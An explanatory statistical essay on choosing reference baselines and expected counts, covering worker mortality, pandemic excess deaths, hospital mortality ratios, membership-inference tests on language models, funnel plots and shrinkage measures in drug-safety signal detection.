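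Comparing workers with one another removes the effect of selection at hiring but not the effect of people leaving. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Healthy worker hire and survivor effects*, studied 93,918 South Korean medical radiation workers, whose SMRs were 0.44 for men and 0.53 for women. In an ordinary regression, the death rate of men with a recorded dose above 1 millisievert was 1.26 times that of the other men. With a method that allows for ill workers leaving, it was 2.55 times. For women, the ratio changed from 2.12 to 0.72, with wide confidence intervals. One millisievert is less than most people receive from natural sources in a year, so radiation is unlikely to explain a ratio of 2.55, and the groups probably still differ in some other way.

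### Which years count as normal?

Analysts can measure excess deaths in a pandemic against the country's own earlier years, which had the same health system and living conditions but no pandemic. They still have to choose which years to use.

Levitt, Zonta and Ioannidis (2023), in *Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021*, calculated excess deaths in 2020–2021 for 33 countries using each of the 66 possible baselines of consecutive years between 2009 and 2019, from single years to the whole period. The table gives P-scores, the percentage excess, for six of the countries.

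| Country | Lowest of 66 | Average | Highest of 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| Slovakia | 0.3 | 9.9 | 20.3 |
| United Kingdom | −1.2 | 4.2 | 10.1 |
| Germany | −4.3 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Sweden | −12.4 | −6.7 | 4.2 |
| South Korea | −24.7 | −13.8 | −1.2 |

In 21 of the 33 countries, some baselines give an excess of deaths and others a deficit. The estimates tend to differ most where mortality had been falling fastest, because an old baseline predicts too many deaths there. Between 2009–2010 and 2018–2019, mortality fell by 23 percentage points in South Korea and by 2.6 in the United States.

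The ranking of countries was much more stable. The United States had the highest excess with 50 of the 66 baselines, and South Korea had the lowest with 59 of them. But this stability applies only to changes in the baseline years. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID‐19 Pandemic*, Nepomuceno, Klimkin and colleagues (2022) also varied the measure of mortality and the method of calculating the baseline for 26 countries. Those two choices caused the largest variations, and the countries' ranks changed.

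Analysts also disagree about whether to extend past trends. Suppose a country's death rate falls by 2 per cent a year. The 2015–2019 average roughly matches the 2017 rate, so the trend puts the 2020 rate about 6 per cent lower. If the average predicts 100 deaths, the trend predicts 94, and 97 observed deaths are a 3 per cent deficit against the average but a 3 per cent excess against the trend. Levitt and colleagues object that a model that projects steep improvement can show excess deaths in a country that did well but improved less than projected. They also doubt that mortality will keep falling in ageing countries. The opposite objection is that a flat average assumes progress stopped just before the pandemic. The right choice depends on what would have happened without the pandemic, which nobody observed.

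A baseline that includes the pandemic over-corrects. If five ordinary years had 100 deaths each and two pandemic years had 120, the average of all seven is 105.7, so the excess in a pandemic year appears to be 14.3 instead of 20. *Assessing COVID-19-Related Excess Mortality Using Multiple Approaches* compared three models for Italy, one of which used data from 2020 and 2021 to estimate its baseline. That model had a smaller typical error than another (654 compared with 805), largely because it used those years. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that a reference is suitable, because a reference that contains the signal will also fit well.

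### When adjustment adds bias to hospital ratios

A hospital's expected deaths depend on recorded facts about its patients, such as age, diagnosis and other illnesses. Case-mix adjustment, which accounts for these facts, assumes that each one carries the same risk in every hospital. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* uses the term "constant risk fallacy" for ignoring differences in that risk between hospitals.

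Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients, 400 of whom have heart failure. In both hospitals, 16 per cent of the patients with heart failure die and 6 per cent of the others do. Hospital A records every case of heart failure, but Hospital B records only half. An analyst who pools the records finds a death rate of 16 per cent for patients with recorded heart failure and 7.4 per cent for the rest.

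| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases of heart failure | 400 | 200 |
| Observed deaths | 100 | 100 |
| O/E without adjustment | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected deaths with adjustment | 109 | 91 |
| O/E with adjustment | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The hospitals have identical patients and identical care, and only the adjustment makes them look different.

Something similar happens with real records. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* gives the example of two identical unconscious stroke patients, one recorded as having a stroke and the other as having fainted. In a British analysis by Mohammed and colleagues, the risks associated with other illnesses and with the type of admission varied considerably between hospitals, which differences in coding and admission practices could explain. Repeated admissions cause another problem, because a patient can die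 only once but adds to a hospital's expected deaths at every admission. If the predicted risk is 10 per cent each time, five admissions add 0.5 to the expected deaths, while one adds 0.1.

Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, studied an English trust whose ratio rose from 0.99 to 1.18 in a year. They plotted observed and expected deaths separately and found that the ratio rose because expected deaths fell by about 16 per cent while observed deaths held steady. Changes in record-keeping can change the expected number even when patients and care stay the same. *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports* found that new rules for coding sepsis in England changed the expected mortality of patients with that diagnosis.

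*Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* found that leaving patients' other illnesses out of the adjustment changed the ratio by more than 0.05 in only 16 per cent of English trusts. This suggests that inconsistent recording of these illnesses doesn't distort most trusts' ratios much, but the test covered only one risk factor. Even a perfect adjustment wouldn't prove that the remaining difference reflects quality of care. The review of deaths at 34 trusts described in the first section found that the share of avoidable deaths barely changed with the ratio.

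Adjustment can also remove the signal. If the expected deaths allow for infections that patients caught in the hospital, a hospital with poor hygiene gets a higher E, which hides some of the deaths that poor hygiene caused. Calculating E from facts that every hospital measures the same way soon after admission can reduce both problems. *Index Blood Tests* does this with blood test results and a score based on vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure.

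### Testing whether a model saw a text

Researchers use reference models to test whether a language model's training data included a particular text, a question that matters for copyright and privacy. The raw score is usually the text's average log-likelihood per token (a word or part of a word). Models predict some texts easily whether or not those texts were in their training data, so the score needs a correction.

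The most obvious reference, the same model before the training in question (the base model), can be almost useless. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) found this in *Leaky Students*, which studied distillation, where a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student writes its own answer to a problem, and training moves its word probabilities towards those of the teacher, which also sees the correct answer. Lu and colleagues tried to distinguish 512 maths problems used in this training from 512 others. With the base model as the reference, the AUROC was 0.513, where 0.5 is chance. With the average of models trained in the same way without any of the 1,024 problems, it was 0.853.

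The invented log-likelihoods in this table show why the base model fails.

| | Problem not in training data | Problem in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Reference model, trained on other problems | −0.70 | −0.90 |
| Model under test | −0.70 | −0.80 |
| Model under test minus base model | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Model under test minus reference model | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Training a model on any maths problems makes it better at other maths problems, though it improves more on some than on others. Subtracting the base model's score leaves this improvement in the corrected score, whereas subtracting the score of a model trained on other maths problems removes it and leaves the effect of having seen the problem being scored.

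The training procedure matters as well as the data, because ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of a fixed answer, while distillation changes how the student words its own answers. A reference fine-tuned in the ordinary way on similar problems might not share those changes in wording, so they would remain in the corrected score. The comparison by Lu and colleagues doesn't show how much the procedure contributes on its own, because the base model was trained with neither the procedure nor the data.

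A base model can work as the reference if the effect of training on an item is large compared with the changes shared by all items, as in Joseph and Hoshen's test of a fine-tuned diffusion model.

Training reference models is expensive, and for large models it's often impossible. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) avoids it for image classifiers by estimating the expected score from the tested model's own scores on similar images. Both errors can occur here. A very different image is a poor guide to how hard the original is to classify. A near-copy gets an unusually high score if the model has memorised the original, so the expected score then includes the memorisation the test is meant to detect. With images made by an image generator, slight variations of a training image scored much like the training image. Stronger variations had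 scores closer to those from models that hadn't seen the original. Scoring the similar images with an early version of the tested model also helped, because that version hadn't yet memorised much.

### Matching or correcting?

Another way to deal with a nuisance is to compare only items that have the same amount of it. Many tests of these methods instead treat texts published before a model's training as seen and later ones as unseen, so the two groups may differ in topic and style. In several such tests, classifiers with no access to the model did better than the methods being tested.

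Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used the same data in the same order but inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 pairs. The documents in a pair had similar length, source and difficulty for the model. The institute's original run, which used the same data without the insertions, served as a reference. The table gives AUROCs for 4,832 pairs in which the model saw the inserted document once and had not seen either document before.

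| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood, no reference | 0.519 |
| Best score without a reference | 0.566 |
| Minus the model before this stage | 0.603 |
| Minus a model trained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 |
| Minus the original run | 0.767 |

Matching removes the difference in difficulty between the groups, but each group still contains easy and hard documents. Seeing a document once raised its average log-likelihood by only 0.022 per token, far less than the differences between documents. A reference removes much of that variation because it scores the same document. Comparing the corrected scores within pairs was more accurate still, and the inserted document scored higher in 85 per cent of pairs.

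Even with the original run as the reference, the score included some nuisance. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv, a site for scientific papers, and training on it made other arXiv papers easier to predict too. Unseen arXiv papers gained 0.042 per token relative to the original run, almost twice the additional gain from being in the training data (0.023). Unseen Wikipedia pages gained only 0.011. If being in the training data adds 0.022 to a Wikipedia page, its total gain is 0.033, below the average for an unseen arXiv paper.

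A single threshold for all sources is too strict for Wikipedia pages. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, a single threshold detected 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents, while separate thresholds for each source detected 16.5 per cent. Matching the threshold to the source therefore helps even when a very good reference is available. To learn which corrected scores are ordinary, the user needs unseen documents of the same kind as the one being tested.

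### Checking a reference

An analyst can check for leftover nuisance by correlating the corrected score with the nuisance among ordinary items. The check should exclude unusual items, because the signal may itself be related to the nuisance.

Lu and colleagues needed this check because their full method subtracts the highest log-likelihood among eight reference models at each token. A tested model that has seen nothing special still beats all eight about one time in nine by chance, and its lead is larger at tokens where the models disagree more. If the models' scores at a token follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the tested model's lead averages 0.061σ, counting it as zero when the model trails, and its shortfall averages 1.485σ, counting it as zero when the model leads. Subtracting 0.041 times the shortfall from the lead therefore gives an average of zero for any σ, and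 0.041 is close to the 0.04 that Lu and colleagues used.

To check this, they treated each reference model in turn as the tested model and compared it with the other seven. None of the eight models had seen the texts. In the medical test, the subtraction reduced the rank correlation between the score and the models' disagreement from 0.331 to 0.011. Across 15 tested models, it also raised the average AUROC from 0.843 to 0.875.

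This check finds under-correction but can miss over-correction. In the factory example, a reference group of workers at other factories that use the chemical would pass it easily. To find over-correction, an analyst needs items with a known signal, such as the documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted themselves.

Repeating the analysis with a second reference shows how much the result depends on the choice of reference. When Lu and colleagues trained their reference models on a different collection of maths problems, the AUROC for the model discussed above fell from 0.916 to 0.772 with the full method. They could still conclude that the model leaks information about its training data, but the estimated leak was smaller. Studies of hospitals rarely make this check. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates*, a review of whether high-mortality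 hospitals provide worse care, found only six studies that recalculated death rates with other methods of risk adjustment.

An item should also not contribute to its own expected score. Let f be the share of the reference population that has a condition, and let r be their death rate divided by that of everyone else. If the two groups have the same age mix, the measured ratio is

r / (1 − f + f × r).

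If a condition triples the death rate and 5 per cent of the reference population has it, the measured ratio is 3/1.10 = 2.73 instead of 3. *Risk of Alzheimer's Disease in Cancer Patients* puts this bias below 10 per cent for ratios under 3 in the case of breast cancer, which about 5 per cent of American women aged 45 or over have had. About 12 per cent of people aged 50 or over have had some kind of cancer, which would reduce a true ratio of 3 to a measured 2.42.

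The same formula applies to hospitals. If one of ten hospitals of equal size has twice the death rate of the others, comparing it with the average of all ten gives a ratio of 2/1.1 = 1.82. With 100 hospitals the ratio would be 1.98, so leaving the hospital out of its own average matters mainly when the reference group is small.

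## What goes wrong when the expected value is small?

Even with a well-chosen reference, a corrected score can be unreliable when the expected count is small, because a chance event can produce a very large ratio. Suppose a drug regulator expects 0.01 reports linking a drug to a reaction and receives one. The ratio of observed to expected reports, O/E, is 100, and the difference, O − E, is 0.99. The table compares this drug–reaction pair with two others, all invented. The last column gives the Poisson probability of at least O reports if the drug has nothing to do with the reaction.

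| Pair | O | E | O − E | O/E | (O − E)/√E | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 1% |
| B | 20 | 4 | 16 | 5 | 8.0 | 0.000001% |
| C | 10,100 | 10,000 | 100 | 1.01 | 1.0 | 16% |

Pair B is by far the strongest evidence of a problem, but none of the three corrected scores ranks it first. The ratio and the standardised difference rank A first, and the plain difference ranks C first. In a database with a million pairs like A, chance alone would produce at least one report for about 9,950 of them. Each would have a ratio of 100 or more and rank above B.

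### How the spread depends on E

Under a Poisson reference, O has mean E and variance E. Subtracting E shifts every possible value equally, so O − E also has variance E. Dividing by E divides the variance by E², so O/E has variance 1/E.

| Score | Variance | Standard deviation, E = 0.01 | Standard deviation, E = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O − E | E | 0.1 | 100 |
| O/E | E/E² = 1/E | 10 | 0.01 |
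| (O − E)/√E | E/E = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The standardised difference has the same variance for every E, but the shape of its distribution depends on E. When E = 0.01, it is −0.1 about 99 per cent of the time and at least 9.9 the rest of the time. Dunning's objection to using normal distributions for rare words also applies here, since a normal distribution would put the probability of a score that high at about 2 × 10⁻²³ instead of 1 per cent. An analyst with small expected counts therefore has to use the exact Poisson probability or change the score.

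### Funnel plots

A funnel plot shows this spread by plotting each hospital as a point, with O/E on the vertical axis and E on the horizontal axis. A horizontal line marks a ratio of one, and curved control limits mark the range that chance would usually produce. Because the ratio has a standard deviation of 1/√E, the 95 per cent limits are roughly 1 ± 1.96/√E. They are 0.02 to 1.98 when E is 4, 0.80 to 1.20 when E is 100, and 0.96 to 1.04 when E is 2,500, so they form a funnel lying on its side.

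*The probability of being identified as an outlier* describes the funnel plot as the method that many now advocate as standard for comparing hospitals' SMRs. British advisory bodies have recommended investigating any provider outside the plot's limits, especially the upper one. *Specifying the Probability Characteristics of Funnel Plot Control Limits* points out that the decision to investigate can rest on a few events.

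Allowing for overdispersion keeps the funnel's limits from meeting as the expected count grows. Pavlou and colleagues plot ln(O/E) with limits at ±1.96 × √(τ² + 1/E) around the target, where τ² is the between-hospital variance. With τ = 0.1, a hospital with 2,500 expected deaths has limits of 0.82 and 1.22 on the ratio scale, and the limits for a far larger hospital are barely narrower.

The limits control false alarms, but they often miss a high death rate in a small unit. Under exact Poisson probabilities, a unit with four expected deaths crosses the upper 2.5 per cent limit only if it has nine or more. If its true death rate is twice the reference rate, that happens in 41 per cent of years. A unit with 100 expected deaths and a doubled rate would cross the limit practically every year. A unit with fewer than 3.7 expected deaths can never fall below the lower limit, because even at the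 reference rate it would have zero deaths in more than 2.5 per cent of years. Being inside the funnel is therefore weak evidence that a small unit provides good care.

### When E is itself an estimate

Analysts often estimate E from limited data, and dividing by a noisy estimate raises the average ratio. Suppose the true E is 10 and O also averages 10, but the estimate of E is 5 half of the time and 15 the other half, independently of O. The estimate is right on average, so O minus the estimate averages zero. The ratio averages 10/5 = 2 when the estimate is low and 10/15 = 0.67 when it is high, which gives 1.33 overall instead of 1. The average rises because an underestimate raises the ratio by more than an equally large overestimate lowers it.

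The bias shrinks quickly as the estimate improves. If the estimate is 9 or 11, the ratio averages 1.01. For modest errors, the excess over 1 is about the square of the relative error, here 0.1² = 0.01.

The problem is worse when the reference count is near zero. If two wards have the same death rate and each average four deaths a year, the ratio of one ward's count to the other's is undefined in the 2 per cent of years when the reference ward has no deaths, and it averages 1.32 in the remaining years. Adding one to the reference count before dividing gives an average of 0.98 over all years. For a Poisson reference count with mean λ, this average is 1 − e^(−λ).

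### How drug-safety analysts calculate E

Drug regulators encounter small expected counts in very large databases. They collect reports of suspected drug reactions from patients, health professionals and manufacturers. One recent analysis, *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, started with 21.6 million records from 2009 to 2025 in the US regulator's database and had 18.3 million left after removing duplicates.

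These databases don't record how many people took each drug or how many reactions went unreported, so analysts can't calculate how common a reaction is among users. They calculate E from the reports themselves, in what they call disproportionality analysis. *Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors with or without angiogenesis inhibitors* gives the usual formula:

E = (reports naming the drug × reports naming the reaction) / all reports.

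E is the number of reports that would name both the drug and the reaction if the two were unrelated. If 100 of a million reports name the drug and 100 name the reaction, E is 100 × 100/1,000,000 = 0.01. A common alternative to O/E, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), divides the reaction's share of the drug's reports by its share of all other drugs' reports. One report naming both gives a PRR of 101, practically the same as the O/E of 100.

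A table of every drug against every reaction has millions of cells, and most hold a 0 or a 1, according to DuMouchel's *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999). Such a table is bound to contain enormous ratios. If a reaction appears in only one of a million reports, and that report names a drug that appears in 100 of them, E is 0.0001 and the ratio is 10,000. Every reaction with a single report produces a ratio like this for the drug named in that report.

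### Adding half a report to each count

Shrinkage pulls an unstable estimate towards a neutral value, and pulls harder when there is less data. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2013), in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*, argue that significance tests alone are inadequate for screening because they mix up the size of an effect with the amount of data behind it. They prefer the ratio O/E, protected by shrinkage. The version in common use is the information component,

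IC = log₂((O + 0.5)/(E + 0.5)).

For pair A, with one report against 0.01 expected, the plain log ratio is log₂(100) = 6.64 and the IC is log₂(1.5/0.51) = 1.56. For pair B, with 20 reports against 4 expected, shrinkage lowers the log ratio only from 2.32 to 2.19, so B now ranks above A. The formula in effect adds half a report to both the observed and expected counts of every pair, which acts as a small amount of evidence for a ratio of one.

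Analysts usually flag a pair if the lower end of a 95 per cent interval for the IC is above zero. An approximate formula for the lower end is

IC − 3.3/√(O + 0.5) − 2/(O + 0.5)^1.5.

With two reports, the IC is at most log₂(2.5/0.5) = 2.32 and the two deductions add up to 2.59, so the lower end is negative however small E is. Flagging a pair therefore takes at least three reports. The table shows how many reports are needed at different expected counts and how often chance alone would produce that many.

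| E | Reports needed | O/E with that many reports | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 300 | 0.00002% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 30 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.37% |
| 10 | 18 | 1.8 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 124 | 1.24 | 1.1% |

The rule works only if the reports are separate cases. If a doctor, a patient and a manufacturer each report the same event and the database stores it under three case numbers, one coincidence is enough to flag a pair with an E of 0.01.

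### Estimating how much to shrink

Adding 0.5 fixes the amount of shrinkage in advance. DuMouchel instead estimated it from the whole table, an approach called empirical Bayes. The method assumes that each pair has a true ratio drawn from a distribution shared by all pairs. It fits this distribution to the counts, then combines it with each pair's O and E to estimate that pair's ratio. The distribution is a mixture of two gamma distributions, so it can describe a large group of ordinary pairs and a small group with widely scattered ratios. The score, called EBGM (empirical Bayes geometric mean), is the geometric mean of the posterior distribution of the pair's true ratio.

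Suppose that 90 per cent of pairs belong to a group whose true ratios average 0.78 (shape 1.4, rate 1.8), and 10 per cent belong to a scattered group whose true ratios average 3.3 (shape 0.2, rate 0.06). The three pairs below all have a raw ratio of 100.

| O | E | (O + 0.5)/(E + 0.5) | EBGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 4.8 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 8.3 | 36.9 |

With one report, the pair has a 29 per cent probability of belonging to the scattered group, and its score stays low. With four reports, the probability is over 99 per cent, and the method stops pulling the ratio towards the ordinary group. Adding 0.5 doesn't adjust in this way, so it still shrinks the third pair's ratio heavily.

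The FDA, the US drug regulator, routinely uses a later version of DuMouchel's method and describes the same pattern in its own data. A pair with one report and a ratio of 10,000 gets a score close to 1, and clear signals become much easier to obtain by the fourth report. Pairs began to score above 5 at a ratio of about 10,000 with two reports, 100 with ten and 10 with twenty.

Some published analyses use the name EBGM for a score without shrinkage. *Safety assessment of laronidase*, a study of a drug for a rare inherited disease, gives the formula for EBGM as O/E. By that formula, a pair with one report and an expected count of 0.01 has an EBGM of 100.

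### Rare words

The same correction works for words. In the earlier example, a rare word with O = 1 and E = 0.1 had the same pointwise mutual information, 2.30, as a word with O = 10 and E = 1. Adding 0.5 to both O and E lowers the rare word's score to ln(1.5/0.6) = 0.92 and the other word's score to ln(10.5/1.5) = 1.95.

A common smoothed version of IDF replaces ln(d/b), where d is the number of documents and b is the number containing the word, with ln((d + 1)/(b + 1)). This keeps the IDF defined when no document contains the word, but it doesn't pull rare words towards a neutral value. In a collection of a million documents, it lowers the IDF of a word found in one document only from 13.8 to 13.1, so a misspelling that occurs once still gets nearly the largest possible weight. The logarithm limits this effect, because a word in one document gets only about twice the weight of a word in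 1,000.

### How much the choice of measure changes the results

Different measures can flag very different numbers of pairs in the same data. *Verification of the “Upward Variation in the Reporting Odds Ratio Scores”* looked for pairs of drugs that might together cause Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. It tested 3,924 pairs in 374,327 cases. A shrinkage measure flagged 712, while three other statistical models flagged 2,112, 1,758 and 637. Nobody knows which pairs cause the syndrome, so these counts show how readily the measures flag pairs, not how accurate they are. The measures also disagreed about which pairs to flag. The model that agreed most with the shrinkage measure had a kappa of only 0.50, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

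Adding half a report to the cells of the most cautious model's table raised its number of flags from 637 to 1,239. This may be because the adjustment doesn't shrink ratios toward 1, as adding 0.5 to both O and E does. For pair A, adding 0.5 to both O and E lowers the ratio from 100 to 2.9. The odds ratio compares the odds of the reaction among the drug's reports with the odds among all others. Adding 0.5 to all four cells of the table raises it from 102 to 151, because this increases the single observed report by 50% and barely changes the three large counts.

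Analysts often run several measures and trust the pairs that all of them flag. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* calls a pair that passes four measures a high-confidence signal. The four measures are calculated from the same four counts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent data sources. The study also checked its results against a second database, which is a stronger test if the two databases share few reports.

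### What shrinkage costs

Shrinkage delays the discovery of rare reactions that a drug really causes. Suppose a drug makes a reaction ten times as common in its reports, and the expected count grows by 0.05 every three months. Reports then arrive at an average rate of one every six months. The plain ratio is high as soon as the first report arrives, but the IC rule needs three reports, which take 18 months on average. E is then 0.3, and the lower end of the interval is just above zero, at 0.06.

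Waiting for a statistic to pass a threshold is reasonable for a mild rash but not for a reaction that can kill. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, note that spontaneous reporting databases are the best source for rare, serious reactions that drugs typically cause, such as torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm. Experts can read individual reports of such reactions without waiting.

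### Screening thousands of pairs

Shrinkage reduces the false alarms from tiny expected counts, but screening many drug-reaction pairs still produces other false alarms. Suppose an analyst screens 100,000 pairs, each with an expected count of 1. In 1,000 of them, the drug makes the reaction five times as common in the reports, and in the rest it has no effect. The table shows the average result for three thresholds.

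| Reports needed to flag a pair | Real signals found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 560 | 362 |
| 7 | 238 | 8 |
| 10 | 32 | 0.01 |

The IC rule requires five reports, and 39 per cent of the pairs it flags are false alarms. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate, here 5 per cent, by the number of tests, requires ten. This almost guarantees no false alarms but misses 97 per cent of the real signals. Requiring seven allows a few false alarms among the flagged pairs but yields many more discoveries. Scotti, Romio and colleagues (2015), in *Should methods of correction for multiple comparisons be applied in pharmacovigilance?*, describe the large number of associations studied at once as a common limitation of these databases. The right threshold depends on how many flagged pairs experts can review.

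Many flagged pairs can still need review. *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation* (Bate, Lindquist and colleagues, 1998) introduced the IC approach and applied it to one quarterly update of the World Health Organization programme's database, which was growing by about 35,000 reports a quarter. The method flagged 1,004 drug-reaction pairs. Of these, 307 involved potentially serious reactions, 53 of the 307 involved new drugs, and 12 of the 53 were missing from the standard reference works.

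Fixing the threshold and the comparison in advance prevents analysts from choosing whichever version gives a signal. The FDA did this when it monitored the 2010–11 influenza vaccines, and found more reports than expected of fever-related seizures in young children after one of them, Fluzone. This was the first vaccine safety signal that the agency detected with the empirical Bayes method alone.

No correction for chance fixes a biased expected count. People take insulin because they have diabetes, so the number of insulin reports that mention high blood sugar will exceed E. More reports make this false signal stronger, because shrinkage has less effect as counts grow.

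### What analysts should report

*The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) cites reviews which found that over 75 per cent of published disproportionality analyses omitted essential information, such as the threshold for a signal or the comparison group. Over 66 per cent overinterpreted their results, for example by claiming that a drug caused a reaction or by calculating its risk from reports alone.

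Fusaroli and colleagues present READUS-PV, a guideline that 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on. It has 14 items for the article and four for its abstract. Analysts should name the database, explain why the analysis is needed, and justify how they cleaned the data and defined the cases and the comparison group. They should also state whether and how they reviewed individual reports, discuss likely biases, and say whether the data and code are available.

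The guideline covers reporting, so an analyst can follow it and still use an unstable ratio. A reply, *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, calls the guideline's practical value in reducing false positives "speculative" and argues that its developers could have tested it on published analyses.
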